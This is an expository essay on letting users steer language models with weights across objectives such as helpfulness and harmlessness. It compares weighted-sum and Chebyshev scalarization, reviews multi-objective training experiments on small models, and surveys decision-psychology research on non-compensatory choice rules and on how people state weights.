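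Suppose the user enters 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. The best mixture of A and C averages (8, 2), where the weighted shortfalls, 0.8 × 2 and 0.2 × 8, are both 1.6. The matching v is (0.2, 0.8), so both products are 0.16 and the hidden weighted sum has equal weights. All mixtures of A and C tie at those weights, and the user's 0.8 and 0.2 determine which one the model reaches.

This makes a big difference to a slider. The table shows the average helpfulness, out of 10, of the best mixture at each weight. The mixture's average harmlessness is 10 minus that score.

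| Weight on helpfulness | Weighted sum | Chebyshev | Smooth, τ = 1 | Smooth, τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | any (tie) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.0 | 10 | 10 |

With the exact Chebyshev score, every step of the slider has the same effect. More smoothing brings back the dead zone near the end and the rapid change in the middle.

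In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) prove a general version for tasks with finitely many states and actions. Each list of positive smooth Chebyshev weights has exactly one best vector of averages, which is Pareto-optimal, and every Pareto-optimal vector is the best one for some weights. The best vector also changes continuously with the weights, and its rate of change is bounded as long as no weight gets too close to zero. Unlike adding entropy to the rewards, smooth Chebyshev scalarization removes the ties without changing the rewards.

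The adaptive weights can make the policy switch back and forth during training. Qiu and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly raises v for the qualities with the largest weighted shortfalls, then updates the policy to increase the resulting weighted sum. In the example with 0.8 and 0.2, a policy that jumps to the best response for the current weights would alternate between A and C. While it gives A, harmlessness has a weighted shortfall of 2, so its weight rises slowly. Once the policy switches to C, helpfulness has a weighted shortfall of 8, so its weight rises four times as fast and the policy soon switches back. Over a long run it gives A about 80% of the time, which produces the intended average of (8, 2), but a developer who kept only the final policy would have A or C. Qiu and colleagues' algorithms allow mixtures of policies for this kind of reason, and they leave efficient algorithms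 for deterministic policies as an open question.

Kubo and colleagues avoid the jumps by penalizing changes from the previous policy. At each step, they use the gradient of the smooth score as weights and improve the weighted sum, with this penalty included. The policy itself then approaches the solution, and the remaining error after k steps is at most proportional to 1/k. The proofs don't cover the neural-network version, but it had the best average rank for hypervolume on eight standard tasks. Hypervolume is the area or volume of score combinations that at least one of a method's outcomes matches or beats.

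### Nine algorithms on language models

Language models are a harder test, because training may not find the best policy for a given score. Lu and Jiang compared nine algorithms for training on several rewards. Five of them, including an equally weighted sum, smooth Chebyshev scalarization and a Lagrangian method that sets minimum levels, combine the rewards. The other four combine or reweight the separate training signals for each objective.

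They looked for cross-objective interference, which they defined as an objective falling from its peak during training by more than the noise and by more than 15% of its range, while at least one other objective improves.

Their covariance law holds for any combined score s, not just a weighted sum. A small training step of size η changes the average of reward m by about

η × the average over prompts of Cov(rₘ, s).

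A hard objective such as accuracy can fall if an easy objective that is negatively correlated with it, such as brevity, dominates the combined score.

The main experiments used maths problems from the MATH-500 dataset, with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. They tested ten methods (the nine algorithms and one that Lu and Jiang designed) on three small models. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Eighteen of those 19 runs were on the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the equally weighted sum caused interference, and eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives. The pattern was similar with GRPO, and Qwen3-8B-Base also improved on all three objectives. Interference therefore depended more on the model than on the algorithm.

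Some of the decline in accuracy probably comes from the conciseness reward. A response earns it only by being shorter than the average of all responses so far in training, so the model has to keep writing shorter answers. When Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on conciseness alone, its responses shrank from 989 tokens to 2. With all three rewards, responses shrank to 113 tokens and accuracy ended at 35.9%, compared with 53.5% after training on accuracy alone. The three-reward model's responses were shorter and clearer, so a user who gave the three rewards equal weight might still prefer it.

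Other runs show optimisation failure. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the equally weighted run scored 0.715 for helpfulness, 0.693 for following constraints and 0.904 for conciseness. A run with weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 scored 0.993, 0.612 and 0.957. With equal weights, the scores total 2.31 for the first run and 2.56 for the second. Conciseness is scored relative to each run's own history, but the second run's total is higher even without it. Training with equal weights therefore didn't find the best policy for equal weights, which a non-convex region of the front can't explain.

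The covariance law explains only some of the declines. On IFEval, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the combined score on about 42% of prompts, and it fell. On MATH-500, accuracy had a negative covariance with the combined score on fewer than 1% of prompts but still fell from its peak. The law describes one step at a time, and Lu and Jiang suggest that training also stalls for some models near poor solutions that favour easy objectives. This is hard to test because the quantities in their formula require too much computation for large models.

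#### How COVER and Chebyshev scalarization did

Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, adjusts the weights based directly on the covariances. After each update, it measures how strongly each reward varies with the training signal across the responses to a prompt, and keeps a running average. If an objective's average falls below a target, COVER raises that objective's weight. It never lowers a weight, though raising one reduces the others' share of the total weight.

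In single runs, COVER lost 4 percentage points of accuracy from its peak on both Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, while the equally weighted sum lost 14 and 20. COVER's results were less impressive when averaged over three runs on the Qwen2.5 model. With a covariance target of 0.15, it ended at 35.1% accuracy, against 35.8% for the weighted sum. With a target of 0.40, it ended at 43.5%, but conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. The covariance never reached that higher target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, to 74% of the total. Starting with more weight on accuracy might have done as well. COVER also failed with a summarising model whose summaries shrank to about four tokens.

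Their Chebyshev method is a weighted sum with adaptive weights, much like the reformulation above. It measures each objective's shortfall from the highest score any response has earned so far and raises the weights of the objectives furthest behind. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base it ended with about 44% accuracy, slightly more than COVER's 42% in the same comparison, but its responses were three to four times as long.

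On IFEval it collapsed to one-token responses, with a helpfulness of 0.000 and a conciseness of 1.000. A method that prioritizes the worst objective should have prevented this. The covariance law may explain why it didn't recover. If every sampled response is one token long, helpfulness doesn't vary between them, so its covariance with any combined score is zero and raising its weight has no effect.

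### Evidence from proteins, city planning and robots

Chebyshev methods have done better outside ordinary language tasks. *Pareto-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning via Smooth Tchebysheff Scalarization* (Bhatnagar, Groth and Madani, 2026) introduces STOMP, which extends DPO, a method that trains on preference pairs, to several rewards. STOMP standardises each reward using its observed distribution and combines the objectives with the smooth Chebyshev function. In tests with three protein language models on three laboratory datasets, it had the highest hypervolume in eight of the nine settings.

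This is good evidence for the method as a whole, though standardising the rewards may account for part of the gain. Single outputs also matter in protein design. An engineer who needs an enzyme that is both active and specific can't get one by averaging an active enzyme with a specific one, so dents between individual candidates are a real obstacle.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, built 19 problems in which an agent divides a city's resources among competing demands. Some have deliberately non-convex fronts, and the evaluation runs each policy without randomness, so mixing can't fill in the non-convex parts. They tried several scalarizations and report that smooth Chebyshev was the most robust on highly non-convex fronts, but they give no scores for the others. On two of the hardest problems, their agent reached only 28% and 30% of the ideal hypervolume, which was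 still the best of the four methods they compared. A trained agent can therefore fall far short of a front that its scalarization could reach in theory.

They also measured whether the agent follows the weights, using an ordering score that is 1 if raising the weight on an objective always raises that objective and 0.5 if there is no relation between the two. On one large problem, with both networks using the smooth Chebyshev score, a graph-based network had more than four times the hypervolume of a simpler one, but its ordering score was 0.54 compared with 0.82. The graph-based agent would have given a user better trade-offs to choose from but almost no control over which one they got.

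Murillo-González and colleagues adjust the smoothing during training. Their method, PASTA, measures how often the training signals for different objectives pull in opposite directions. It smooths more when conflict is high and otherwise gradually sharpens the score. They trained a robot to search for objects while limiting its exposure, and averaged the hypervolume over eight weight vectors:

| Method | Hypervolume |
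|---|---|
| Exact Chebyshev | 0.122 |
| Smooth Chebyshev, τ = 0.01 | 0.125 |
| Smooth Chebyshev, τ = 10 | 0.200 |
| Weighted sum | 0.199 |
| PASTA | 0.291 |
| PASTA with τ fixed at 5 | 0.290 |
| PASTA without conflict removal | 0.187 |

The plain Chebyshev methods did worse the closer they came to the exact maximum. PASTA did much better than the weighted sum, but adapting the smoothing hardly contributed, since a fixed value did equally well on average. Most of the gain came from conflict removal, which removes the part of each objective's training signal that opposes another objective. Without it, PASTA scored slightly below the weighted sum.

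Their formula for how heavily each objective counts in the gradient also mistakenly omits the factor wᵢ. With heavy smoothing, the printed formula counts all objectives nearly equally, whatever weights the user chose.

### Ideal points, noise and the meaning of the weights

The result depends on the ideal point as well as the weights. Suppose a developer overestimates the best possible helpfulness and uses (20, 10) for the medicine question. With equal weights, the best policy is then to choose A every time, because even A falls 10 points short on helpfulness. Developers often have to estimate the ideal point during training. Jiang and colleagues use the highest rewards seen so far, and acknowledge that updating this estimate when a reward sets a new high can make training less stable. The weights also depend on the reward scales, as in a weighted sum, and a developer who rescales a reward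 must rescale the ideal point too.

When the function applies to averages, a further problem is noise, because the trainer has to estimate the averages from a sample. A small batch often contains mostly A or mostly C, so the coin toss between them looks less balanced than it is. At equal weights, with fewer than 16 responses per estimate, the trainer would on average wrongly rate the coin toss below always giving B.

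Even with perfect training, the user has to know what the weights mean. In a weighted sum, weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness make one point of helpfulness worth four points of harmlessness. In a Chebyshev score, the same weights let harmlessness fall short of its ideal by four times as many points as helpfulness. Someone who says that helpfulness is four times as important may have neither in mind.

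For some users the Chebyshev reading is closer. Take the user with utility 0.8 log r₁ + 0.2 log r₂, who enters 0.8 and 0.2 as the weights, and let each ideal point combine the best score on each quality:

| Front | Preferred point | Weighted sum gives | Chebyshev gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter circle | (0.894, 0.447) | (0.970, 0.243) | (0.872, 0.489) |
| Straight line, r₁ + r₂ = 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) |
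| Quarter circle stretched to twice the helpfulness | (1.789, 0.447) | (1.985, 0.124) | (1.846, 0.385) |

The Chebyshev result is much closer on all three fronts, and exactly right on the straight one. But a user whose utility is 0.8r₁ + 0.2r₂ would do worse with it. On the straight front, this user wants (1, 0), which is worth 0.8, but the Chebyshev score selects (0.8, 0.2), which is worth 0.68.

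## Do people decide by weighted sums?

A weighted sum is a compensatory rule, meaning that enough of one quality can make up for a lack of another. Psychologists and market researchers have also described non-compensatory rules, in which nothing can make up for certain shortcomings. If people choose by such rules, weights may be the wrong way to describe what they want.

In conjunctive screening, a person sets a minimum for every quality and rejects any option that falls below any of them. Suppose someone requires a score of at least 3 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Of the three medicine responses, they would reject the full list (A) for its harmlessness score and the refusal (C) for its helpfulness score, and accept only B, which scores 4 on both. No weighted sum ranks B first, so no choice of weights selects the only response this person would accept.

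A disjunctive rule accepts an option that is outstanding on at least one quality. With a threshold of 9, A and C pass and B fails. Someone collecting slogans might use this rule to keep any that are very funny or very clear.

In lexicographic choice, a person ranks the qualities by importance and takes the option that scores highest on the first. Each later quality matters only if the options tie on all the earlier ones. Someone who puts helpfulness first chooses A. In a variant called the lexicographic semi-order, differences too small to notice also count as ties.

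In satisficing, which Herbert Simon proposed in 1955, a person considers the options one at a time and takes the first that meets a set of minimums. This saves the effort of looking at every option. With minimums of 3, someone who sees the responses in alphabetical order rejects A, takes B and never looks at C.

In Amos Tversky's elimination by aspects (1972), a person instead picks an important quality, drops every option below the cut-off for it, and repeats this with another quality until one option is left. The online entry *Elimination by aspects* gives the example of a traveller who drops all hotels with fewer than three stars, then narrows the list by walking distance from the beach and by guest reviews. If the cut-offs are 3 and helpfulness comes first, the person drops C, then A, and is left with B. If the cut-offs are 5, the person drops both B and C in the first round and chooses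 A without considering harmlessness. A conjunctive screen with cut-offs of 5 would reject all three.

### What weights can and can't imitate

Weights can reproduce a lexicographic order when there are finitely many possible scores. If both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, two options that differ in helpfulness differ by at least 1, and their harmlessness scores differ by at most 10. If helpfulness has more than ten times the weight of harmlessness, as with 0.92 and 0.08, the more helpful option always ranks higher, and harmlessness only breaks ties. On a continuous scale no ratio is large enough, because two options can differ in helpfulness by an arbitrarily small amount.

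The economist Gérard Debreu showed in the 1950s that no real-valued utility function, linear or not, can represent a lexicographic order on a continuum. If one could, then for each level x of helpfulness, the option (x, 1) would have a higher utility than (x, 0), and the gap between the two utilities would contain a rational number. These gaps would not overlap, because both options at a higher level of helpfulness rank above both options at a lower level. Each level would therefore need its own rational number, but there are more real numbers x than rational numbers, so no such function exists.

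This matters less for a steerable model than it may seem, because the model only has to find the top option on one front, not rank every option. Putting all the weight on helpfulness finds that option unless several tie for most helpful.

Cut-offs are harder to imitate. A conjunctive screen that requires at least 3 on both attributes accepts (3, 3) and rejects (10, 0) and (0, 10). With any weights that add up to one, (3, 3) totals 3, and at least one of the rejected options totals 5 or more. A disjunctive rule that requires at least 9 on either attribute accepts (9, 0) and (0, 9) but rejects (8, 8). With the same kind of weights, (8, 8) totals 8, and at least one of the accepted options totals 4.5 or less. So no combination of weights and a pass mark can reproduce either rule.

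A weighted sum of transformed scores comes much closer. Suppose a developer replaces each score r with

1 / (1 + e^(−2(r − 3))),

which is near 0 well below 3 and near 1 well above it. A becomes about (1, 0), B becomes (0.88, 0.88) and C becomes (0, 1). B now wins at every helpfulness weight between about 0.12 and 0.88, and a steeper curve would imitate a sharp cut-off even more closely. But the curve has to be in place before the user touches the weights, and it fixes the cut-off at 3 for everybody.

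Weights on the raw scores can sometimes select the model that a person with a cut-off wants, at least when the cut-off applies to average scores. Suppose the front is a quarter circle of radius 10 and the user wants the most helpful model whose average harmlessness is at least 3. That model scores 9.54 on helpfulness and 3 on harmlessness, and weights of 0.76 on helpfulness and 0.24 on harmlessness select it. But the right weights change when the front changes, as they do with a smooth utility.

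Some decision rules don't fit any utility function, linear or not. Someone who satisfices with minimums of 3 chooses between B and a better response at (6, 6) by taking whichever comes first. A semi-order can even produce cyclic preferences. Suppose a person puts helpfulness first but ignores differences in it below 1, and compares X = (5, 6), Y = (5.8, 4) and Z = (6.6, 2). This person prefers X to Y and Y to Z, because helpfulness counts as tied in both pairs and harmlessness decides. But they prefer Z to X, because the difference in helpfulness between those two is large enough to count.

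### Watching people choose

In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1986), Payne, Bettman and Johnson recorded how people gather information before they choose. Sixteen students each made 40 choices among four gambles. Every gamble had the same four possible outcomes, with payoffs of up to $9.99, and the students knew that one of their choices would be played for real money. The screen hid all the numbers behind boxes, which the students opened by moving a mouse. The software logged the order in which they opened the boxes and the time they spent on each. The students could have calculated a weighted sum for each gamble by using the probabilities of the outcomes as weights.

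The students changed their approach to suit the problem. When one outcome was much more likely than the others, they spent 44% of their time on it, compared with 34% for the most likely outcome when the probabilities were similar. They also more often compared the gambles one outcome at a time, instead of studying one whole gamble and then the next. A 15-second limit cut the number of boxes they opened per choice from 35 to 17 and made their attention more uneven.

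The order of search is only indirect evidence against weighted sums, since someone could compare gambles one outcome at a time and still add up the weighted differences. The uneven attention is stronger evidence, because a weighted sum requires all the numbers. Once the students had practised, the shortcuts did little to worsen their choices. With 15 seconds to choose, they achieved 63% of the possible gain in expected value over random choice in the second half of the session, compared with 61% with no time limit.

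Market researchers usually see only the final choice, so they compare how well different models fit it. In *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*, Gilbride and Allenby (2004) built a two-stage model. The person first rules out the options that fail a screen, then compares the rest in the usual compensatory way. On choices between cameras, conjunctive screening fitted better than disjunctive screening.

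Screening may account for much of what people choose. Hauser, Ding and Gaskin (2009), in *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions*, cite evidence that knowing which products a customer considers explains 80% of the uncertainty in choice models. This doesn't tell us how the customer screened the products, though, and one possible way is to drop those with the lowest weighted totals.

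A shopper may rule out cameras above a certain price to save time, even though they would gladly buy an excellent one that cost slightly more. Or they may not have the money. When a steerable model does the comparing, only the lack of money is still a reason to rule cameras out. *Simple Models for Multiattribute Choice with Many Alternatives* found that, for options described by yes-or-no attributes, elimination can be a good shortcut even for someone with linear preferences. So weights may still work well for someone who eliminates options.

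### Why weighted sums predict so well

A weighted sum can predict people's choices without describing how they make them. Johnson and Meyer (1984), in *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*, had people choose apartments from sets of different sizes and analysed their accounts of how they chose. The attributes people used and the fitted weights changed with set size as the researchers had predicted. The data didn't support their other prediction, that the compensatory (weighted-sum) model would predict less accurately.

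*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) is the best-known defence of linear models. In one example, a psychology department's admissions committee rated applicants, and its ratings correlated at 0.19 with those that faculty later gave the same students. A sum of test scores, college grades and the college's selectivity, each standardised and equally weighted, correlated at 0.48 with the faculty ratings. Even when the weights were drawn at random, with only their signs chosen sensibly, the average correlation was 0.39.

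Dawes also reports an experiment in which people had to learn the values of ellipses that varied in size, eccentricity and greyness. The true value was the sum of the three pairwise products, ij + jk + ik, with no linear terms, but an equally weighted sum of the three features still had a correlation of 0.97 with it. In all five studies he tabulates, a linear model fitted to people's judgements was more accurate than the people themselves, presumably because it left out their inconsistencies. He borrows the word "paramorphic" for such models, which simulate a judgement without implying that the judge calculates anything.

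This is a good answer to anyone who rejects weights merely because people use shortcuts. Dawes explains that a sum at least points in the right direction, because a higher score on each predictor goes with a better result whatever the other scores are. He adds that moderately wrong weights do little harm. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

Dawes adds that this robustness seems to hold as long as the predictors aren't negatively correlated. However, two qualities are always negatively correlated along a Pareto front.

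### The same defence on a Pareto front

If X and Y have equal spreads and a correlation of ρ, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y is (4 + 5ρ)/(5 + 4ρ):

| Correlation between the two qualities | Correlation between the two totals |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0 |
| −0.9 | −0.36 |

Along a front, more of one quality always means less of the other. For points spaced evenly along a quarter circle, the correlation between the qualities is −0.92. The correlation between the two totals is then −0.45, so options that score well with one set of weights tend to score badly with the other. Johnson, Meyer and Ghose made this kind of objection to compensatory models of consumer choice in 1989.

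The objection is weaker when there are more than two qualities. Two qualities can rise together while a third falls, so some correlations on a front may be positive.

A simulation by Payne and colleagues shows that it still matters with up to eight options. They generated random choice problems with two, five or eight options and as many qualities, and tested how close simpler rules came to a weighted sum. A score of 1 means always finding the option with the highest weighted sum, and 0 means doing no better than chance. They ran everything twice, once with all the options and once with the dominated ones removed, which leaves a Pareto front.

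| Rule | All options, similar weights | All options, unequal weights | Front only, similar weights | Front only, unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Lexicographic | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Satisficing | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Equal weights do very well when some options are simply bad, but they lose more than half their accuracy when only real trade-offs are left, and satisficing drops almost to chance. Accuracy here is measured against a weighted sum, so the simulation can't show whether people have linear preferences. It does show that using the wrong weights or the wrong rule on a Pareto front reduces accuracy far more than Dawes's examples suggest.

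In one of those examples, the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and policymakers couldn't agree how to weigh stopping power against the risk of injury. Equal weights picked a bullet that was better on both counts than the one in use, and everyone accepted it. Dawes mentions in a footnote that only eight bullets were on the Pareto frontier and that any weighting rule would have chosen one of them. Equal weights were certain to avoid the inferior bullets, but the choice among the eight still depended on the weights.

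The form of the utility also matters more among responses on a front than among ordinary ones. For the user who values a response by its lower score, an equally weighted sum has a correlation of 0.87 with utility if helpfulness and harmlessness vary independently and evenly from 0 to 10. Most researchers would consider that an excellent fit. But for the three medicine responses, the sums are 10, 8 and 10 and the utilities are 0, 4 and 0, so the correlation is −1. A system could learn weights for this user from ordinary responses, pass a test on more ordinary responses, and then fail when it used those weights to choose among responses on the front.

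There is some evidence on the other side. *Correlation Conflict and Choice* (1993) predicts that people will use more of the information and make more trade-offs when the attributes are more negatively correlated. If so, people would make the most trade-offs on a front. That would be evidence against cut-offs but not necessarily for weighted sums, because a user who multiplies the two scores also makes trade-offs and prefers B. The heart transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues supports the linear model more directly. All its comparisons lay on a front with six measures, and fitted weights still predicted about three quarters of people's answers.

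### Choices between model responses

Recent studies of language models have much larger samples, though they mostly use ordinary responses rather than ones from a front. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, fitted a choice model to about 115,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare anonymous responses from two models. Voters can prefer either response, call it a tie or call both bad, which they did in 15% of votes.

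That option suggests that many voters have some minimum standard, but not necessarily one for each quality. In the choice model, a response's utility is the sum of terms for its accuracy, its style and the model that wrote it. A voter rejects both responses when neither total is high enough, so a pleasant style could make up for an error.

Fradkin and colleagues had a language model grade the accuracy of each response from 0 to 10. They then estimated separately how much each step down the scale lowered a response's value to users, so that some steps could matter more than others. Accuracy was the most valued attribute of a response, but how much it mattered depended on the prompt and differed widely between users. The results can't show whether individual users have strict cut-offs, because the researchers fitted an accuracy curve with the same shape for everyone and let only its size vary.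 If different users had sharp drops at different scores, the drops would blend into a gentle slope.

The weights also seem to depend on the conversation. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) analysed over 7,500 conversations and found that people whose prompts were more toxic gave higher ratings to toxic responses. One set of weights per person would not capture this if the same person is polite in some conversations but not in others.

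People can agree on how two responses differ and still disagree about which is better. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven human judges found the first response warmer and the second more direct, but they split three to four on which they preferred. Different weights on warmth and directness would explain the split, but so would a minimum standard for completeness. The first response was truncated in the dataset, and some judges may have rejected it for that reason, regardless of its warmth.

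*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 people who rated 29,347 responses, usually several to the same prompt. The ratings were associated at least as strongly with length, formatting and refusal language as with text measures of qualities such as factuality and safety. The weight someone gives to helpfulness may therefore partly be a weight on length.

People differed consistently in how much some of these features mattered to them, but most had only about six conversations, too few to estimate personal weights well. Information about the individual improved the prediction of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a stronger model shared by everyone improved it by 1.11 points. This somewhat resembles Dawes's finding that the exact weights hardly matter, and it has the same limitation. The ratings of responses to a single prompt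 typically ranged over 52 points out of 100, so many of the comparisons probably included a response that was plainly worse. To test whether people use weights or cut-offs when the difference would affect their choice, researchers would need to show them responses like A, B and C, where every gain on one quality is a loss on another, and see how often they choose B.

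## Can people state their weights accurately?

Even someone who judges responses by an exact weighted sum may be unable to state the weights. Decision analysts, who help people choose between options such as sites for a power plant, have studied this problem since the 1970s. Many use multi-attribute value theory, which Keeney and Raiffa developed in 1976.

In this theory, each option gets a score on each attribute, from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 1 for the best, and the analyst compares the options by their weighted sums. An attribute's weight is therefore the value of moving it from its worst level to its best, relative to doing the same for the other attributes. It isn't the attribute's general importance, and it is meaningless without knowing those two levels.

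Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness each range over 10 points and have a weight of 0.5, so each point is worth 0.05. If the available models all score between 6 and 8 for helpfulness, the full range of helpfulness is worth 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, while that of harmlessness is still worth 0.5. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights are about 0.17 and 0.83, even though the user values each point of helpfulness as much as before.

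A steerable model that adds up raw reward scores instead needs weights that reflect the value of one point on each score. *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* gives the general rule that weights in a sum must be proportional to the value of a unit change in each term. Dividing each stated weight by the range of its score makes the conversion. Here 0.17/2 and 0.83/10 are both about 0.083, so the raw weights, scaled to sum to 1, are still 0.5 and 0.5. The conversion is easy if people take the ranges into account when they state their weights, but they mostly don't.

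### Ignoring the range

Researchers test whether people can state their weights accurately by asking for the weights, changing the range of one attribute and asking again. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), von Nitzsch and Weber found that people adjusted their weights less than multiattribute utility theory requires. The shortfall was larger when people directly stated the ratio of one attribute's importance to another's than when the researchers inferred the weights by regression.

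*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects the results of such experiments on an index that is 1 for full adjustment and 0 for none. The average was 0.34 in both von Nitzsch and Weber's study and a 2005 study by Gedenk and Sattler. In a 1976 experiment, students judged other students' performance from mid-term and final exam marks, and changing the range of marks had no effect on the weights.

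Suppose someone values a point of helpfulness and a point of harmlessness equally, and helpfulness has a range of 2 points while harmlessness has a range of 10. The correct weights are then 0.17 and 0.83. If this person starts from 0.5 and 0.5 and moves only a third of the way to the correct weights, they state 0.39 and 0.61. Dividing these weights by the ranges makes a point of helpfulness count about three times as much as a point of harmlessness.

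Monat shows how this can lead to a bad choice. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each, then compares three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the cheapest car scores 10 for price and the most expensive scores 0, the cheapest beats the most expensive by 7 points to 3, even though the most expensive is better in every other way. The buyer meant the 0.7 weight for price in general, but here it applies to a difference of only $200. Monat calculates that the cheapest car would still win, narrowly, with an index of 0.62.

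Some researchers think that people who ignore the range are answering a different question, not making a mistake. Monat cites work by Beattie and Baron, who found no range sensitivity in five of six experiments and argued that people have "true" weights that don't depend on the options. The exception used unfamiliar scales of leadership and interpersonal skills, for which participants had no ranges of their own in mind. Monat suggests that people who call a car's performance twice as important as its style are thinking of ranges from their own experience, and that analysts should ask what those ranges are.

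This would give the weights a definite meaning, but different people have different ranges in mind. When Monat asked 42 students and staff to imagine a very poor price for a family car, their answers ran from $22,000 to $60,000. Two people with the same weight on price could therefore disagree about how much saving $1,000 is worth. Von Nitzsch and Weber also found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than weights for other ranges, although Monat objects that they didn't ask people for their own extremes.

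### Splitting a quality into parts

Weights also depend on how finely the analyst divides the attributes. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight the same three objectives, described by three, four, five or six attributes. Objectives described in more detail received significantly more weight. The effect appeared with several ways of asking, but was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from judgments of whole options.

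One explanation is that people start from equal weights and don't adjust them enough. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2025) attributes this explanation to a 2007 paper by Jacobi and Hobbs. Suppose a user's true weights are 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, but the user moves only halfway from equal weights to the true ones. With two sliders, the user enters 0.55 and 0.45. If the developer splits safety into three equally important parts, equal weights are 0.25 each, so the user enters 0.425 for helpfulness and about 0.19 for each part of safety. Safety's total weight is now 0.575, higher than the weight for helpfulness, although the user's preferences haven't changed.

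The drift towards equal weights, called the equalising bias, is hard to detect from group averages. If half of a group gives helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and the other half gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5 even though nobody chose equal weights. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) make this objection to earlier studies, which drew conclusions about individuals from averages across large groups.

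*Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* found that splitting an attribute can raise or lower its weight. The paper suggests that people's answers mainly reflect how they rank the attributes, not how strongly they care about each one. For example, suppose a user gives 100 points to helpfulness, the most important attribute, and 50 to safety, the next. Safety then has a third of the weight. If the developer splits safety into two attributes and the user gives them 50 and 40 points, safety's total weight rises to 47%.

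### Choosing and matching

Even when people can see the ranges, the weights they state depend on the task. Suppose a user compares a response that scores 6 for helpfulness and 8 for harmlessness with one that scores 9 for helpfulness. In a matching task, the user states what harmlessness score would make the second response equally good. If the answer is 5, the user values 3 points of helpfulness as much as 3 points of harmlessness, so the weights are equal.

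The user should then have no preference between (6, 8) and (9, 5). But people who have to choose tend to favour the option that is better on the attribute they consider most important. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988; reprinted 2012) describes this tendency, which researchers call the prominence effect. If harmlessness is the more important quality to this user, they will probably choose (6, 8). A system that learned weights from such choices would give harmlessness more than half the weight, while one that used the matching answer would give it exactly half.

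*Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that people give the most important attribute more weight when they are trying to tell options apart, as in choice, than when they are trying to make them equal, as in matching. If so, neither task is simply a faulty measure of weights the user already has. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* found that judgments on a rating scale fell between choice and matching. A slider resembles a rating scale, so it may give yet another set of weights.

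### Better ways to ask

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, review these biases and advise against asking directly for importance, for example by having people divide 100 points among the attributes. The usual alternative is swing weighting, which Edwards and Barron built into their SMARTS method in 1994. For models that score from 6 to 8 on helpfulness and from 0 to 10 on harmlessness, it works like this:

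1. Imagine a model with the worst score on both qualities, (6, 0).
2. Decide which quality to raise to its best score first, and give that change 100 points. Suppose the user picks harmlessness.
3. Rate the other change against it. A user who values every point equally would give 20 to raising helpfulness from 6 to 8.
4. Divide by the total of 120, which gives 0.17 for helpfulness and 0.83 for harmlessness.

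A steerable model that takes raw weights would then have to divide these by the ranges, as before.

The trade-off method is a form of matching. The analyst asks what harmlessness score y would make (6, y) as good as (8, 0). If the user answers 2, the full range of helpfulness is worth as much as the first 2 points of harmlessness. If every point of harmlessness has the same value, those 2 points make up a fifth of the value of its full range, and the weights are again 0.17 for helpfulness and 0.83 for harmlessness. But if they make up 40% of that value, because avoiding the most dangerous answers matters most, the weights are 0.29 and 0.71. So the analyst needs to know how value rises with the score before calculating the weights.

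Finding that curve introduces another bias. In one common procedure, the analyst suggests a score, and the person adjusts it until its value is halfway between those of the worst and best scores. In an experiment with 320 people, Sun and colleagues found that the suggested score changed the curves and the overall values of the options. Leaving out the suggestion, or countering it with an opposite one, reduced the effect.

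The trade-off method may have its own anchor, because the analyst compares every other attribute with the most important one. Sun (2026), in *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, examines a version that adds the least important attribute as a second reference point to balance the first.

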